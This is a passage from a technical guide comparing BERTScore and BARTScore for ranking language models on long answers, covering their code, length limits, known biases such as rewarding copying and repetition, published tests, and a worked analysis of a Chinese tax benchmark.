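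Prompts are short phrases that the program adds to the text, such as "in other words". For comparisons with a reference, Yuan and colleagues collected 34 prompts, placed each before the predicted text, and averaged the resulting scores. This requires 34 runs per answer in each direction. Nearly all the prompts improved agreement with human ratings of overlap in meaning, but only a few improved it for factual correctness. For translation, they used the single prompt "such as", which raised the correlation from 0.205 to 0.238 for German and by at most 0.005 for the other six languages. A prompt probably matters less on a long answer, because it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens.

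With the authors' code, the calculation looks like this:

```python
from bart_score import BARTScorer
scorer = BARTScorer(device="cuda:0",
                    checkpoint="facebook/bart-large-cnn")
scorer.load(path="bart.pth")      # paraphrase version; omit for news
precision = scorer.score(references, candidates)
recall    = scorer.score(candidates, references)
f_score   = [(p + r) / 2 for p, r in zip(precision, recall)]
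```

The first list passed to `score` holds the texts that BART reads, and the second holds the texts it predicts. Swapping them turns precision into recall without warning. The code also has a function for several references per question, which returns either the mean or the highest score. Every question must have the same number of references. The function predicts each reference from the same text, so it gives recall when the candidates come first. For precision, the evaluator has to call `score` once for each reference and combine the results.

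### Length limits and other languages

The original BARTScore code cuts each text at 1,024 tokens (under 800 English words) without warning. This limit is twice that of BERTScore's default encoder and enough for many long answers. But LM-Polygraph's *lm_polygraph.generation_metrics.bart_score module* has a default limit of 256 tokens, or about 190 words, so an evaluator who keeps the default would score only the opening of most long answers.

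Truncation distorts precision and recall as it does with BERTScore, and evaluators can check for it the same way, by counting tokens with BART's tokenizer.

Splitting long texts is harder with BARTScore than with BERTScore, because each token's probability depends on all the text BART has read. An evaluator can split the predicted text into passages, score each one, and average the scores weighted by length, but BART still has to read the other text whole. A scoring model with a longer input limit makes that possible for longer texts. For example, LED, which has BART's architecture but relates distant tokens with less computation, can read 16,384 tokens. Its scores are on a different scale from BART's, and the original tests of BARTScore did not include it.

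BART was trained mainly on English text, and all of Yuan and colleagues' translation tests used English candidates and references. BARTScore still returns a normal-looking score for an answer in Chinese or Greek, because its tokenizer breaks unfamiliar characters into fragments and BART assigns probabilities to those. That score is a poor measure of the answer's quality. Scoring answers in another language requires a model trained on that language, and rankings from that model need to be checked separately against human ratings.

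### What raises the score

Copying the source is the most reliable way to raise the score. He et al. submitted whole news articles as summaries of themselves. With the news version of BART, the copied articles scored −0.37 for faithfulness and the reference summaries −1.38, which correspond to token probabilities of 0.69 and 0.25. The copies also scored higher on recall (−2.83 against −3.25) and slightly higher on the F score, and scored lower only on precision. The researchers attribute this to averaging over tokens, which doesn't penalise excess length. Using the sum instead ranked the reference summaries higher, but they point out that a sum would favour summaries that are too short.

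Repetition can also raise precision. When He et al. added 30 copies of a summary's last four tokens to its end, average precision rose from −2.72 to −1.45, because BART assigns a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs. Recall hardly changed. A long answer could likewise gain precision by restating its conclusion several times or repeating a mistake. If the reference has "40,000" and the answer has "90,000", the first "90,000" is improbable, but the second is less so because the decoder has already seen the first.

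Longer texts may therefore have an advantage. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) found that most versions of BARTScore tended to give longer summaries higher scores when no reference was available. The pattern was similar but weaker with a reference.

Cutting off the end of a summary should lower its score. When He and colleagues did this to news summaries, recall fell as they removed more text, but precision did not fall consistently. With the paraphrase version, however, recall did not fall when they put a summary's sentences in the wrong order. They recommend reporting recall together with the other directions.

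Wang and colleagues warn that metrics built on a single model's probabilities may reward fluent but inaccurate text. But fluency alone doesn't guarantee a high score. In a *DiffScore* test, BART read articles and predicted altered summaries. Fluent but irrelevant summaries averaged −4.23, lower than the −3.01 average for relevant summaries with damaged wording. BARTScore thus separates text on the right subject from text on the wrong one, but that doesn't help with Answer B, which is on the right subject.

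The worked example shows why Answer B would score well despite its false figure. Replacing "yearly turnover below" with "annual sales are under" lowers the total log-probability by 7.4. Replacing "40,000" with "90,000" lowers it by 4.4, or by 6.7 if BART gives the false figure a probability of only 0.001. So a harmless change of wording lowers the total more than an error that could lead a trader to break the law. The gap widens over the whole sentence because Answer B copies 16 of its 17 words. If those words average a probability of 0.9 and the false figure gets 0.001, Answer B scores −0.51. Answer A would score about −1.67 if the rest of it is as hard to predict as the phrase in the table.

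Answer C, the long correct one, uses most of the reference's words, so BART should predict the reference more easily from C than from A, which probably gives C the higher recall. C's precision is harder to guess, because the added explanation is absent from the reference but much of it consists of predictable words. Answer B is likely to come first either way.

As with BERTScore, each error affects the score less in a longer answer. In a 300-token answer, the less probable version of the false threshold lowers precision by 6.7/300, or about 0.02. That is around a hundred times the drop in the BERTScore example, but BARTScore's scale is also much wider. An answer in its own words loses points for rewording in every sentence, while one that follows the reference's wording loses points only where it is wrong.

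### The original tests

Yuan and colleagues compared BARTScore with human ratings on 16 datasets of translations, summaries and short texts about restaurants and hotels generated from structured data. They defined 22 settings, such as the fluency of summaries in one dataset, and BARTScore beat the best existing metrics in 16 of the 22. The table gives average answer-level correlations, using Kendall's coefficient for translation and Spearman's for the rest. The last column gives results for the best version of BARTScore on each dataset with prompts added.

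| Task | BERTScore | Plain BART | News version | Paraphrase version | With prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | 0.317 | 0.281 | 0.317 | 0.331 | 0.337 |
| Summaries | 0.217 | 0.465 | 0.499 | 0.497 | 0.518 |
| Text from data | 0.193 | 0.190 | 0.228 | 0.242 | 0.270 |

The large lead on summaries is weak evidence about long answers, for two reasons. In eight of the nine ratings behind that row, BART's input included the source article, which ordinary question answering doesn't have. Four of the nine also came from a dataset with only 60 articles and seven systems that differed clearly in quality. On those four, plain BART averaged 0.65 and BERTScore 0.15.

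The remaining rating measured how many of the reference's points a summary covers, which is the test closest to completeness in a long answer. BARTScore's best version scored 0.488 and BERTScore 0.440, but ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, scored 0.498. In the translation tests, where BART also compared candidates with references, BARTScore's best version scored 0.02 higher than BERTScore.

None of the reference-based tests used long texts. Yuan and colleagues grouped translations by reference length to check whether length affects the correlation with human ratings, and references in the longest group had 45 to 54 tokens. BARTScore's correlation was more stable across the groups than those of the other metrics, but that doesn't show how it behaves at 500 tokens.

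Yuan and colleagues also looked for bias by comparing BARTScore's ranking of 24 summarization systems with a human ranking. Ten of the systems were extractive (they copy sentences from the article) and 14 were abstractive (they write new ones). BARTScore was noticeably worse at telling good systems from bad ones among the extractive systems than among the abstractive ones. Yuan and colleagues expected this to matter less as abstractive systems became more common. It may still matter in law, where one answer may quote a statute at length and another may explain it.

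*DiffScore* repeated the tests in 2026. BERTScore and BARTScore scored nearly the same on translation (0.343 and 0.342). BARTScore kept its lead on summaries (0.519 against 0.273) and had a smaller lead on text generated from data (0.240 against 0.207). G-Eval, an LLM judge that used GPT-4, scored 0.306 on translation, 0.460 on summaries and 0.245 on text from data. *DiffScore*'s own metric, whose scoring model predicts each token from the words on both sides of it, beat BARTScore on all three tasks, by 0.014 on translation and 0.070 on text from data.

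### Two modified versions

*Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT*, the work on chip-design assistants, turns BARTScore into a percentage. Even a perfect copy of the reference scores below zero, because BART is never certain that the next token will be a copy. The paper therefore divides the score of such a copy by the candidate's score:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{BARTScore}(\text{ref}\to\text{ref})}{\text{BARTScore}(\text{ref}\to\text{cand})} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{\text{BARTScore}(\text{ref}\to\text{ref})}{\text{BARTScore}(\text{cand}\to\text{ref})}$$

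Both scores are negative, so their ratio is positive. If a copy of the reference scores −0.9 and the candidate scores −2.7, precision is −0.9 / −2.7 = 0.33. The paper uses the paraphrase version of BART, averages over four prompts, and takes the mean of precision and recall as F1. On 100 real questions from engineers, its eight models had F1 scores from 31.9% to 44.6%.

The paper gives the range of this ratio as 0 to 1, but it can exceed 1 if a candidate is easier to predict than the reference, as very repetitive text may be. A useless answer can also score above zero. On questions with the relevant documents removed, one model answered "I don't know" 64 times out of 100 and still had a recall of 16.7%.

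Unlike the baseline rescaling of BERTScore, this division can change a ranking. Suppose a copy of the reference scores −0.5 on one question and −1.0 on another. Model K scores −1.0 and −4.0, and model L scores −2.0 and −2.5. L has the better raw average, −2.25 against −2.50. After division, K gets 0.50 and 0.25 and L gets 0.25 and 0.40, so K has the better average, 0.375 against 0.325. Evaluators who normalize should therefore publish the raw averages too.

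The other modification adapts BARTScore to legal text. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Resource Court Judgment Summarization for Common Law Systems*, call it LTScore. It replaces BART with two models, LED and the chat model Vicuna, which they fine-tuned on court judgments and their summaries, and it averages the two models' scores. It also gives legal terms more weight. For each pair of texts, the program finds phrases from a glossary of legal terms by Hong Kong's Department of Justice and keeps the 100 most important, based on how often they occur in the text and how rare they are elsewhere. It rescales their importance to a value $w$ between 0 and 1, and each token in such a phrase gets the weight

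$$\omega_t = 1 + e^{w}$$

while every other token gets 1. A legal term therefore counts between 2 and about 3.7 times as much as an ordinary word.

The description of LTScore has two problems that affect reimplementation. The printed formula doesn't divide by length. Without that step, every extra token would lower the score, and legal terms would lower it most. The text describes F1 as the arithmetic mean of precision and recall, but the formula uses the harmonic mean. With a precision of −2 and a recall of −4, the arithmetic mean is −3.00 and the harmonic mean is −2.67.

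The evidence for LTScore is thin. Liu and colleagues report that it correlates with ROUGE about as well as BARTScore does, but this only shows that the metrics are similar. They had annotators compare summaries for informativeness, fluency and repetition, but didn't test LTScore against those judgments. They also used LTScore to rank versions of LED and Vicuna, the same two models that compute it, so the rankings may have the bias He and colleagues found. The extra weight on legal terms wouldn't help catch the error in Answer B, because the error is in a number, which a glossary of legal terms doesn't contain.

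## Why the two metrics can put models in a different order

When BERTScore and BARTScore rank two models differently, the evaluator can often trace the disagreement to a setting or some feature of the answers. Such disagreements occur in real evaluations, including one of 19 models on Chinese tax questions, but a made-up pair of models shows the simplest cause more clearly.

### Precision compared with recall

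An evaluator scores models X and Y on the same questions. BERTScore gives X a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.70, and gives Y 0.62 and 0.86. Their F1 scores are 0.747 and 0.721, so X comes first. The evaluator then computes BARTScore from candidate to reference and gets −3.1 for X and −2.6 for Y, so Y comes first.

BARTScore's recall is based on predicting the reference from the candidate, so the evaluator has compared BERTScore's F1 with BARTScore's recall. The table adds invented BARTScore scores for predicting the candidate from the reference.

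| | Model X | Model Y | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.80 | 0.62 | X |
| BERTScore recall | 0.70 | 0.86 | Y |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.747 | 0.721 | X |
| BARTScore precision | −2.1 | −2.9 | X |
| BARTScore recall | −3.1 | −2.6 | Y |
| BARTScore F score | −2.60 | −2.75 | X |

The two metrics rank the models the same way on precision, on recall and on F. Model X's answers stay close to the reference but leave things out, while model Y's cover more of the reference and add a lot that isn't in it. The first check is therefore to compute precision, recall and F with both metrics. This also shows whether the two text lists were swapped in the BARTScore call.

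The metrics can still disagree when their directions match. If Y's BARTScore precision were −2.5, its F score would be −2.55, and Y would lead X on BARTScore's F while still trailing on BERTScore's F1. Both metrics would still rank X and Y the same way on precision and on recall, so the disagreement would come from how each metric combines the two.

X's lead on F1 also depends on weighting precision and recall equally. He et al. recommend giving recall more weight, because when they cut more off the end of news summaries, BERTScore's precision rose and offset the fall in recall. Y overtakes X once recall has more than about 58% of the weight in the harmonic mean, and at two thirds Y leads by 0.762 to 0.730.

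Averaging can change the order too. The BERTScore package computes F1 for each answer, and the mean of those values is never higher than the F1 of the mean precision and recall. If half of X's answers had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.45, and the other half 0.65 and 0.95, X's mean precision and recall would still be 0.80 and 0.70. But its average F1 would be 0.691, which could put it behind Y.

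### Answer length

Extra text usually lowers BERTScore's precision, as with Answer C, and leaves its recall the same or higher. BARTScore's precision can rise or fall, depending on how predictable the extra text is.

A 100-token answer might have a BERTScore precision and recall of 0.90 and a BARTScore precision of −1.8. Suppose the model then adds 200 tokens of general explanation, whose best-match similarity to the reference averages 0.60 and whose log-probability averages −1.2. If recall stays the same, BERTScore's precision drops to 0.70 and its F1 to 0.79, while BARTScore's precision improves to −1.4.

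The copying test by He and colleagues shows a real reversal of this kind when BERTScore is included. The scores are averages over 100 news articles, each with ten reference summaries. The BARTScore figures come from the paraphrase version of BART. The BERTScore figures are far below the usual raw range, so they must have been rescaled.

| | Human summary | Copied article |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.181 | −0.177 |
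| BERTScore recall | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.223 | 0.065 |
| BARTScore precision | −4.02 | −4.22 |
| BARTScore recall | −3.75 | −2.95 |
| BARTScore F score | −3.89 | −3.58 |

The two metrics give the same order on precision and on recall, but not on F. BERTScore's F1 ranks the human summaries first, while BARTScore's F score ranks the copied articles first, because the copies gain much more in BARTScore's recall than they lose in its precision.

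Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, measured the effect of length on a larger set of models. They tested 39 models for use in the German public sector. The figures here concern summaries of EU laws, Swiss court decisions, ministry publications and other administrative documents, not question answering. The overall score averaged BERTScore, the share of summaries in German, factual correctness, and a second embedding metric that compares whole summaries. For factual correctness, GPT-4o Mini split each summary and its reference into claims and checked which claims they shared.

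Mistral Large 3 ranked first overall and on factual correctness, but 16th on BERTScore. GPT-OSS 120B ranked 2nd on factual correctness and 29th on BERTScore. BERTScore fell as summaries grew longer relative to their references (a correlation of −0.37), while factual correctness did not depend on length. The two measures conflicted only for six models whose average summary was more than three times as long as the reference, and they ranked the other 33 models consistently.

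Dalerci and colleagues did not compute BARTScore, so their results show only how length affects BERTScore. They also don't show that BERTScore was wrong about the six models, because the judge condensed long summaries into about as many claims as short ones, which removed the padding before scoring. A lower score is fair if a user asks for a short summary and gets a long one, but less fair if the prompt sets no length and the expert who wrote the reference happened to be brief.

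The question-answering results can't show whether length itself lowers scores. Longer answers tended to score lower, but the models that wrote the longest answers were weak on every measure. Smollm 1.7B, for example, wrote answers 52 times as long as the references.

A model may be concise on one task and wordy on another. Mistral Large 2.1 kept its answers to 0.83 times the length of the references but wrote lists of topics 21 times longer than expected. The evaluator therefore needs to measure length on the questions being evaluated, by dividing each answer's token count by its reference's and taking the median ratio for each model. If one model's median is above three, the evaluator can compare the models again on only the questions where their answers have similar lengths. If the two metrics then put the models in the same order, the difference in length probably caused the earlier disagreement.

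### Fluent and formulaic wording

Stock phrases raise BARTScore's precision and lower BERTScore's. Many models end an answer on law or tax by advising the reader to consult a professional. BART can predict most of such a sentence from its first few words, but the reference answer probably contains nothing similar.

Suppose a 200-token answer has a BERTScore precision of 0.82 and a BARTScore precision of −2.40, and the model adds a 30-token disclaimer. If the disclaimer's tokens have an average best similarity of 0.62 and an average log-probability of −0.8, BERTScore precision falls to 0.79 and BARTScore precision rises to −2.19. The two metrics could then rank two models in opposite orders when the models differ only in whether they add such a disclaimer.

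Repetition can also raise BARTScore. In He and colleagues' repetition test, the paraphrase version's F score rose from −3.89 to −3.02, a bigger gain than copying the whole article produced. They list repetition as a weakness of every version of BARTScore but not of BERTScore. But the effect depends on the version and the amount of repetition. On translations, ten copies lowered the paraphrase version's score slightly, from −1.87 to −1.96, and raised the news version's from −2.17 to −1.89.

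An evaluator can find out how much of a model's BARTScore comes from its wording by scoring each answer against the reference for a different question. Precision should drop sharply. If one model still leads by about as much as before, its lead comes from how it writes, since the references are now unrelated to the answers. Deleting disclaimers and repeated headings from every answer and scoring again is a more direct test, but it requires knowing which phrases to delete.

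The opposite can happen to a correct answer in plain language. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite summaries in seven ways that kept them true to the source, including simpler sentences, synonyms and logically equivalent negations. The originals and rewrites were then scored with the news version of BART, given passages from the source document. Scores fell for nearly all seven kinds of rewriting on summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, but changed little on summaries of science fiction stories and computer science papers.

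Mujahid and colleagues suggest that long sentences and legal jargon make BART's probabilities less stable. They did not test BERTScore, so it is unclear whether it would have scored the rewrites more fairly. But their results suggest that BARTScore could rank a model that explains the law in everyday words below one that keeps the court's phrasing.

### Rare terms, figures and article numbers

A rare legal term or a citation of a statute section changes BARTScore much more than BERTScore. A tokenizer may split "section 14(3)(b)" into about eight pieces, and if the reference answer doesn't cite that section, BART will assign several of them a low probability. In a 100-token answer, eight tokens with an average log-probability of −5 lower BARTScore precision from −2.0 to −2.24, which reduces the geometric mean of the token probabilities by about a fifth. If those eight tokens have a best similarity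 of 0.70 in BERTScore and the other 92 average 0.86, BERTScore precision falls by only 0.013.

A model that cites statutes exactly gains on BARTScore when the references cite the same provisions and loses when they explain the rule without citing it, even if every citation is correct. To check for this, the evaluator can print the ten least probable tokens in each answer. If most of them belong to citations and figures, the evaluator can replace every citation and figure in the answers and references with the same placeholder, then score again to see whether they caused the reversal in the ranking. The placeholder scores are useful only for finding the cause, because they leave out the details that make a tax answer right or wrong.

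### Tests with deliberate errors

In *MENLI*, Chen and Eger (2022) tested how the metrics respond to false details, using pairs of texts much like Answer A and Answer B in the sales tax example. One text in each pair was a paraphrase of the reference, and the other was a copy of the reference with one error inserted. A metric passed if it scored the paraphrase higher. For example, one reference gave annual trade as more than $100 billion. The paraphrase spelled out "one hundred billion dollars", and the false copy had $814 billion.

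The test used nine kinds of content error, including wrong numbers, names and pronouns, and added or removed negations. It also used three kinds of language error, such as spelling mistakes. The table shows the percentage of cases each metric passed. Guessing would score 50%.

| Metric | Summaries: all errors | Summaries: content only | Translations: all errors | Translations: content only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
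| ROUGE | 18.5 | 11.7 | 34.3 | 28.7 |
| BERTScore F1 | 59.8 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 60.9 |
| BARTScore precision | 69.7 | 69.2 | 67.4 | 64.2 |
| BARTScore F score | 78.8 | 79.2 | 78.4 | 77.8 |

BARTScore's F score did much better than BERTScore's F1 on both summaries and translations. BARTScore's precision was clearly ahead on summaries but only slightly ahead on translations, so the choice between BARTScore's precision and F score mattered about as much as the choice of metric. If one model rewords the reference correctly and another copies its phrasing but introduces errors, BARTScore's F score is more likely than BERTScore's F1 to rank the correct model first. It still scored the inaccurate copy higher about one time in five.

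The average also hides the errors that matter most in tax. On translations, most of the established metrics did worst on names, numbers and pronouns, with pass rates between about 29% and 70%. For instance, BARTScore's F score was higher for a sentence that had "Nicole" in place of "Reagan" (−1.527) than for a correct paraphrase (−2.104). BERTScore was higher for a copy that called George W. Bush "she" (0.982) than for a correct paraphrase (0.980).

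The results depend heavily on how hard the comparison is. Chen and Eger cite another study in which recent metrics were right more than 95% of the time. That study compared a translation with a damaged version of itself, so it did not test whether a metric prefers a correct rewording to a false near-copy. He and colleagues used the easier design when they negated sentences and switched names in news summaries, and both BERTScore and BARTScore passed. They also searched for small edits that BERTScore fails to penalize, and found that it gave a slightly higher score when "seven coworkers" became "eight coworkers". BERTScore missed such substitutions in only some sentences, so He and colleagues could not derive a general rule from them.

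BARTScore also leads on errors that real systems made. In Yuan and colleagues' test of faithful and unfaithful sentences, the news version of BARTScore was right 83.6% of the time, compared with 71.3% for BERTScore and 83.9% for people. But the metrics could compare the sentences with the source, which they usually can't do for long answers.

Later tests are less favourable to BARTScore. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) corrupted summaries of long financial reports by dropping words, swapping neighbouring words and replacing words with ones that BERT predicted. BERTScore and BARTScore both reached an accuracy of 60%. However, the edits were random, and only some of them would have made a statement false.

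*FinNuE* tested BERTScore alone, on sentences from company filings, financial news and social media in which only a number changed. With an encoder from the original BERT family, BERTScore ranked the variant with the closest number above the one with the most distant number 92% of the time when the changes were random and 83% when they were systematic, such as multiplying by ten. When the test compared number changes in two different sentences, accuracy fell to 67% and 48%, respectively. FinBERT, an encoder trained on financial documents, did no better.

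The results across different sentences matter more for ranking models, because a model's average combines scores from many questions. They imply that the deduction for a wrong figure depends more on the surrounding sentence than on the size of the error. However, tax questions often need something different from what the test measured, because if the law sets a threshold of 40,000, answers of 41,000 and 90,000 are equally false and a good metric should penalize both.

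### Empty and broken answers

A few failed answers can lower a model's average BARTScore a lot because log-probabilities have no lower limit. Suppose model P scores −2.50 on each of 100 questions. Model Q scores −2.40 on 97 of them, but on the other three it outputs unrelated characters and scores −8 each time. Q's average is −2.57, so P ranks first. On BERTScore, P gets 0.870 on every question, while Q gets 0.880 on the 97 good answers and 0.74 on the three failed ones. Q's average is 0.876, so Q ranks first.

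Q would come first on both metrics if the evaluator compared medians, or if they converted each BARTScore back into a probability before averaging. The conversion limits how much a single answer can lower a model's average, and Mujahid and colleagues use it to make BARTScore comparable with other metrics. In the example, P would average 0.082 and Q 0.088. But a model that fails on three questions in a hundred may be a bad choice for a tax office, so the evaluator should report the number of failed answers next to the median.

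The ranking can also depend on how the models fail. Repetition can raise BARTScore's precision, while empty answers lower BERTScore most. The BERTScore package gives an empty candidate a raw score of 0, whereas unrelated texts score around 0.83 with the default English encoder. Three empty answers in a hundred would lower a model's average by about 0.026, which may be more than the difference between two good models. After rescaling, each empty answer would score roughly −4.9.

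To find these cases, the evaluator sorts each model's answers by score, reads the ten lowest for each metric, and counts those that are empty, garbled, cut off or refusals.

### Different input limits

BERTScore's default encoder reads about half as many tokens as the original BARTScore code, so it cuts off the end of an 800-token answer that BARTScore reads in full. Compared with BARTScore, BERTScore then favours models that put their main points first over models whose best material comes late. The reverse happens with a BARTScore package that stops at 256 tokens, because BARTScore then cuts off more of the answer than BERTScore does.

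To test whether the input limits cause the disagreement, the evaluator can cut every candidate and reference to 510 tokens and compute BARTScore again. RoBERTa and BART tokenize English text the same way, so one cut works for both metrics. If the new BARTScore ranking matches BERTScore's, the input limits caused the disagreement, and computing BERTScore passage by passage gives the fairer comparison.

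Truncation may also have affected some results in *MÖVE*. Dalerci and colleagues used a multilingual BERT with the same token limit as RoBERTa, and the reference summaries of EU laws averaged 818 tokens. Unless they split the texts, BERTScore would have covered less than two thirds of an average reference in that set. The references in the other three sets were much shorter, averaging 75 to 333 tokens.

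Mujahid and colleagues avoid the limit by scoring one sentence at a time. For each summary sentence, their program finds the most similar source sentences, adds some of the text around each, scores the summary sentence against each of these passages and keeps the best score. It then averages these scores over the sentences. The same method would work with a long reference answer, but it gives a five-word sentence as much weight as a fifty-word one, so it can rank models differently from the usual average over tokens.

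### A scoring model that doesn't suit the language

When the two metrics disagree on Greek or German answers, BARTScore is the first one to suspect, because BERTScore at least switches to a multilingual encoder for those languages.

But a multilingual encoder can also make it harder to notice when a model answers in the wrong language. If a user asks a question in German and the model answers in English, the English words may still match their German equivalents fairly well. Dalerci and colleagues found that several small models often did this. Only 39.6% of Smollm 1.7B's summaries were in German, and only 45.8% of those by EuroLLM 1.7B, a model designed for European languages. They included the share of German summaries in the overall score because their other measures partly ignore language. Running a language detector on all the answers before scoring finds such cases.

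*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) tested how well BERTScore and BARTScore, each with several scoring models, could tell valid non-English text written for programmers from text with added noise. The two metrics did about equally well on average, but BARTScore's results varied more across scoring models, and each metric did no better than guessing with some of them. Noise that targeted particular tokens caused a larger drop than noise spread evenly over the text. The paper takes this as a sign that the metrics reward the presence of certain tokens more than a meaningful order.

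An evaluator can test a scoring model on the language of the answers by scoring each reference answer against a paraphrase, then against the reference answer to another question on the same subject. A suitable scoring model gives the paraphrase the higher score nearly every time. If only one metric passes this test, the evaluator should disregard the other's ranking.

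## A worked case: 19 models on Chinese tax questions

Few published rankings include both metrics for every model. *TaxPraBen* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes both for 19 models on five Chinese tax tasks, so readers can rank the models by each metric and see where the rankings differ. The models are old by now. Four are commercial (GPT-4o, Grok 3, Baidu's ERNIE-3.5 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT), and the other 15 are open models with 6 to 30 billion parameters, none newer than early 2025.

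The benchmark has 14 datasets with 7,300 items in all. Six have answers that a program can check, such as exam options. Three require structured output, which Hu and colleagues score with BERTScore, adding exact matching of amounts or criminal charges for two of them. The other five, with 2,900 items in all, ask for free text, which they score with both BERTScore and BARTScore. Every model did each task zero-shot, with only the instruction, and one-shot, with one solved example in the prompt.

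### The references

| Task | Items | Reference length in characters: average (longest) | Origin of the references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting a legal provision | 200 | 115 (514) | text of the law |
| Summarizing tax news | 1,000 | 115 (236) | summaries from a tax news site |
| Tax questions | 700 | 47 (532) | ChatGPT, from official documents and guides |
| Message-board questions | 500 | 143 (814) | replies by the tax administration |
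| Summarizing online opinion | 500 | 298 (445) | ChatGPT |

Only the opinion summaries are long, at around 200 English words. The average reference answer to a tax question is a single sentence, but the prompt allows up to 300 characters, so a model can follow the instructions and still write six times as much as the reference.

ChatGPT drafted the references for two of the five tasks, and a team of 50 students from taxation, finance, computer science and related subjects, some of them undergraduates, checked and corrected the drafts. ChatGPT is also one of the ranked models, and its references could favour models that write like it. On opinion summaries, GPT-4o and ChatGPT are among the top four on both metrics, but so are Grok 3 and ERNIE-3.5. On the tax questions, ChatGPT and GPT-4o rank in the middle. We can't tell from the scores alone how large any such advantage is.

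Another weakness of the message-board references is that they can cite notices newer than the model being scored. One user asks whether a levy on cultural businesses is still halved this year. The official reply says yes and cites a 2025 notice that runs to the end of 2027. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so it could guess the "yes" from earlier rules but would have to invent the citation. An answer that cited an older notice in the same official style would differ from the reference by a few characters, and neither metric would penalize it much.

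### A length limit counted in tokens

Hu and colleagues capped answers at 300 tokens for question answering and summaries, and at 200 for other tasks. They justify the cap by estimating that the longest reference, at 814 characters, comes to 200 to 300 tokens. That ratio fits English text, but a Chinese character takes roughly half a token to two tokens, depending on the tokenizer, so the same reference would need roughly 400 to 1,600 tokens.

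The cap matters most for opinion summaries, because the prompt asks for about 300 characters. If the limit counts each model's own tokens, as such limits usually do, a model that uses more than one token per character is cut off before it finishes. The ranking then partly reflects how compactly each tokenizer encodes Chinese.

### A Chinese scoring model and an English one

Hu and colleagues used chinese-xlnet-base for BERTScore and bart-large-cnn for BARTScore, and they describe both as supporting Chinese. The first does, because it is HFL's *Chinese Pre-Trained XLNet*, a version of XLNet trained for Chinese. XLNet is an encoder from the same period as BERT. The Chinese version isn't the BERTScore package's default for Chinese, and Hu and colleagues don't report which layer they used or whether they rescaled the scores.

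The second is the news version of BART. It was pre-trained in English, according to Hugging Face's *BART (large-sized model), fine-tuned on CNN Daily Mail*, and its database record, Facebook's *bart-large-cnn*, lists English as its only language.

BART's tokenizer splits most Chinese characters into two or three fragments, which mean nothing separately. BART can predict these fragments partly because the way computers encode characters allows only certain fragments to follow others. It can also copy from the reference, which should make fragments that appear there more probable. Figures, percentage signs and Latin letters work as they do in English. But BART has no means of matching two different Chinese phrases that both mean "taxpayer".

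On Chinese text, this BARTScore probably works as a rough measure of literal overlap, with extra sensitivity to numbers. The highest BARTScore in the benchmark, ERNIE-3.5's −3.869, is consistent with this because it came from reciting provisions, the one task where a good answer repeats the reference word for word.

The fragments also use up BART's input limit of 1,024 tokens. At two to three tokens per character, that is about 350 to 500 characters, so the code's default settings would cut off the longest references.

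The direction of the score is also uncertain. Hu and colleagues write it as BART(Ref, Gen), which suggests that BART reads the reference and predicts the answer, so the score would measure precision. They call it a reconstruction error, which should be better when lower, but they treat higher scores as better. Results from Google's Gemma support the precision reading. In the zero-shot setting, it scored −7.288 on news summaries, −7.287 on tax questions and −7.289 on message-board questions. The references in these tasks have nothing in common, so the three scores should have differed if BART had been predicting the references. They would be nearly equal if BART was predicting almost the same text each time, which would happen if Gemma returned an empty or fixed output. Gemma also got none of the multiple-choice or calculation questions right in that setting.

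If that is correct, the benchmark sets BERTScore's F1 against BARTScore's precision, a mismatch that can reverse the order of two models by itself.

### Where the rankings agree

Ranking the 19 models by each metric and correlating the ranks gives the following Spearman coefficients.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting a legal provision | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Summarizing tax news | 0.99 | 1.00 |
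| Tax questions | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Message-board questions | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Summarizing online opinion | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These coefficients are surprisingly high for a Chinese encoder and an English BART. A few very weak models could inflate them, because any metric will rank those models last. But on one-shot opinion summaries, the coefficient is still 0.96 without the eight weakest models, so they account for little of it.

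Failed answers may explain the agreement better. Across the 19 models, the two averages for one-shot opinion summaries lie almost exactly on a straight line (a Pearson correlation of 0.998):

$$\text{BARTScore} \approx -8.34 + 4.67 \times \text{BERTScore}$$

The BERTScore averages run from 0.808 for GPT-4o down to 0.063 for ChatGLM3. A summary in Chinese on the right subject would score far above 0.063, and the BERTScore package gives empty answers a zero, so ChatGLM3 probably returned nothing for most of the posts. If the models wrote comparable summaries and differed only in how often they failed to write one, both averages would fall in proportion to the share of failures, and the models would form a straight line like this one. The agreement between the two metrics would then reflect only the failure rate, which a much simpler program could measure.

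Among the four commercial models, which presumably failed seldom, the order is less settled:

| Model | BERTScore | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.808 | −4.663 |
| ERNIE-3.5 | 0.793 | −4.616 |
| Grok 3 | 0.792 | −4.669 |
| ChatGPT | 0.769 | −4.710 |

In the one-shot setting, GPT-4o leads on BERTScore and ERNIE-3.5 leads on BARTScore. ERNIE-3.5's BARTScore is 0.047 higher, which means its average token probability is about 5% higher. GPT-4o's BARTScore fell by 0.049 between settings, from −4.614 zero-shot to −4.663 one-shot, and it led on both metrics zero-shot. The table doesn't show which of the two models summarizes better.

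### Tax questions

The tax questions are the closest match to ranking models on long-form answers, and the two metrics' rankings differ most on them. The table shows zero-shot results for 11 of the 19 models, with each model's rank among all 19 in brackets. The combined score is the benchmark's average of the two metrics. The last column comes from a separate dataset of 700 single-choice questions in the style of China's tax agent exam, where a program checks the chosen letter.

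| Model | BERTScore | BARTScore | Combined | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-3.5 | 0.531 (2) | −4.126 (1) | 0.559 (1) | 0.589 (2) |
| GLM4 | 0.538 (1) | −4.649 (3) | 0.537 (2) | 0.460 (5) |
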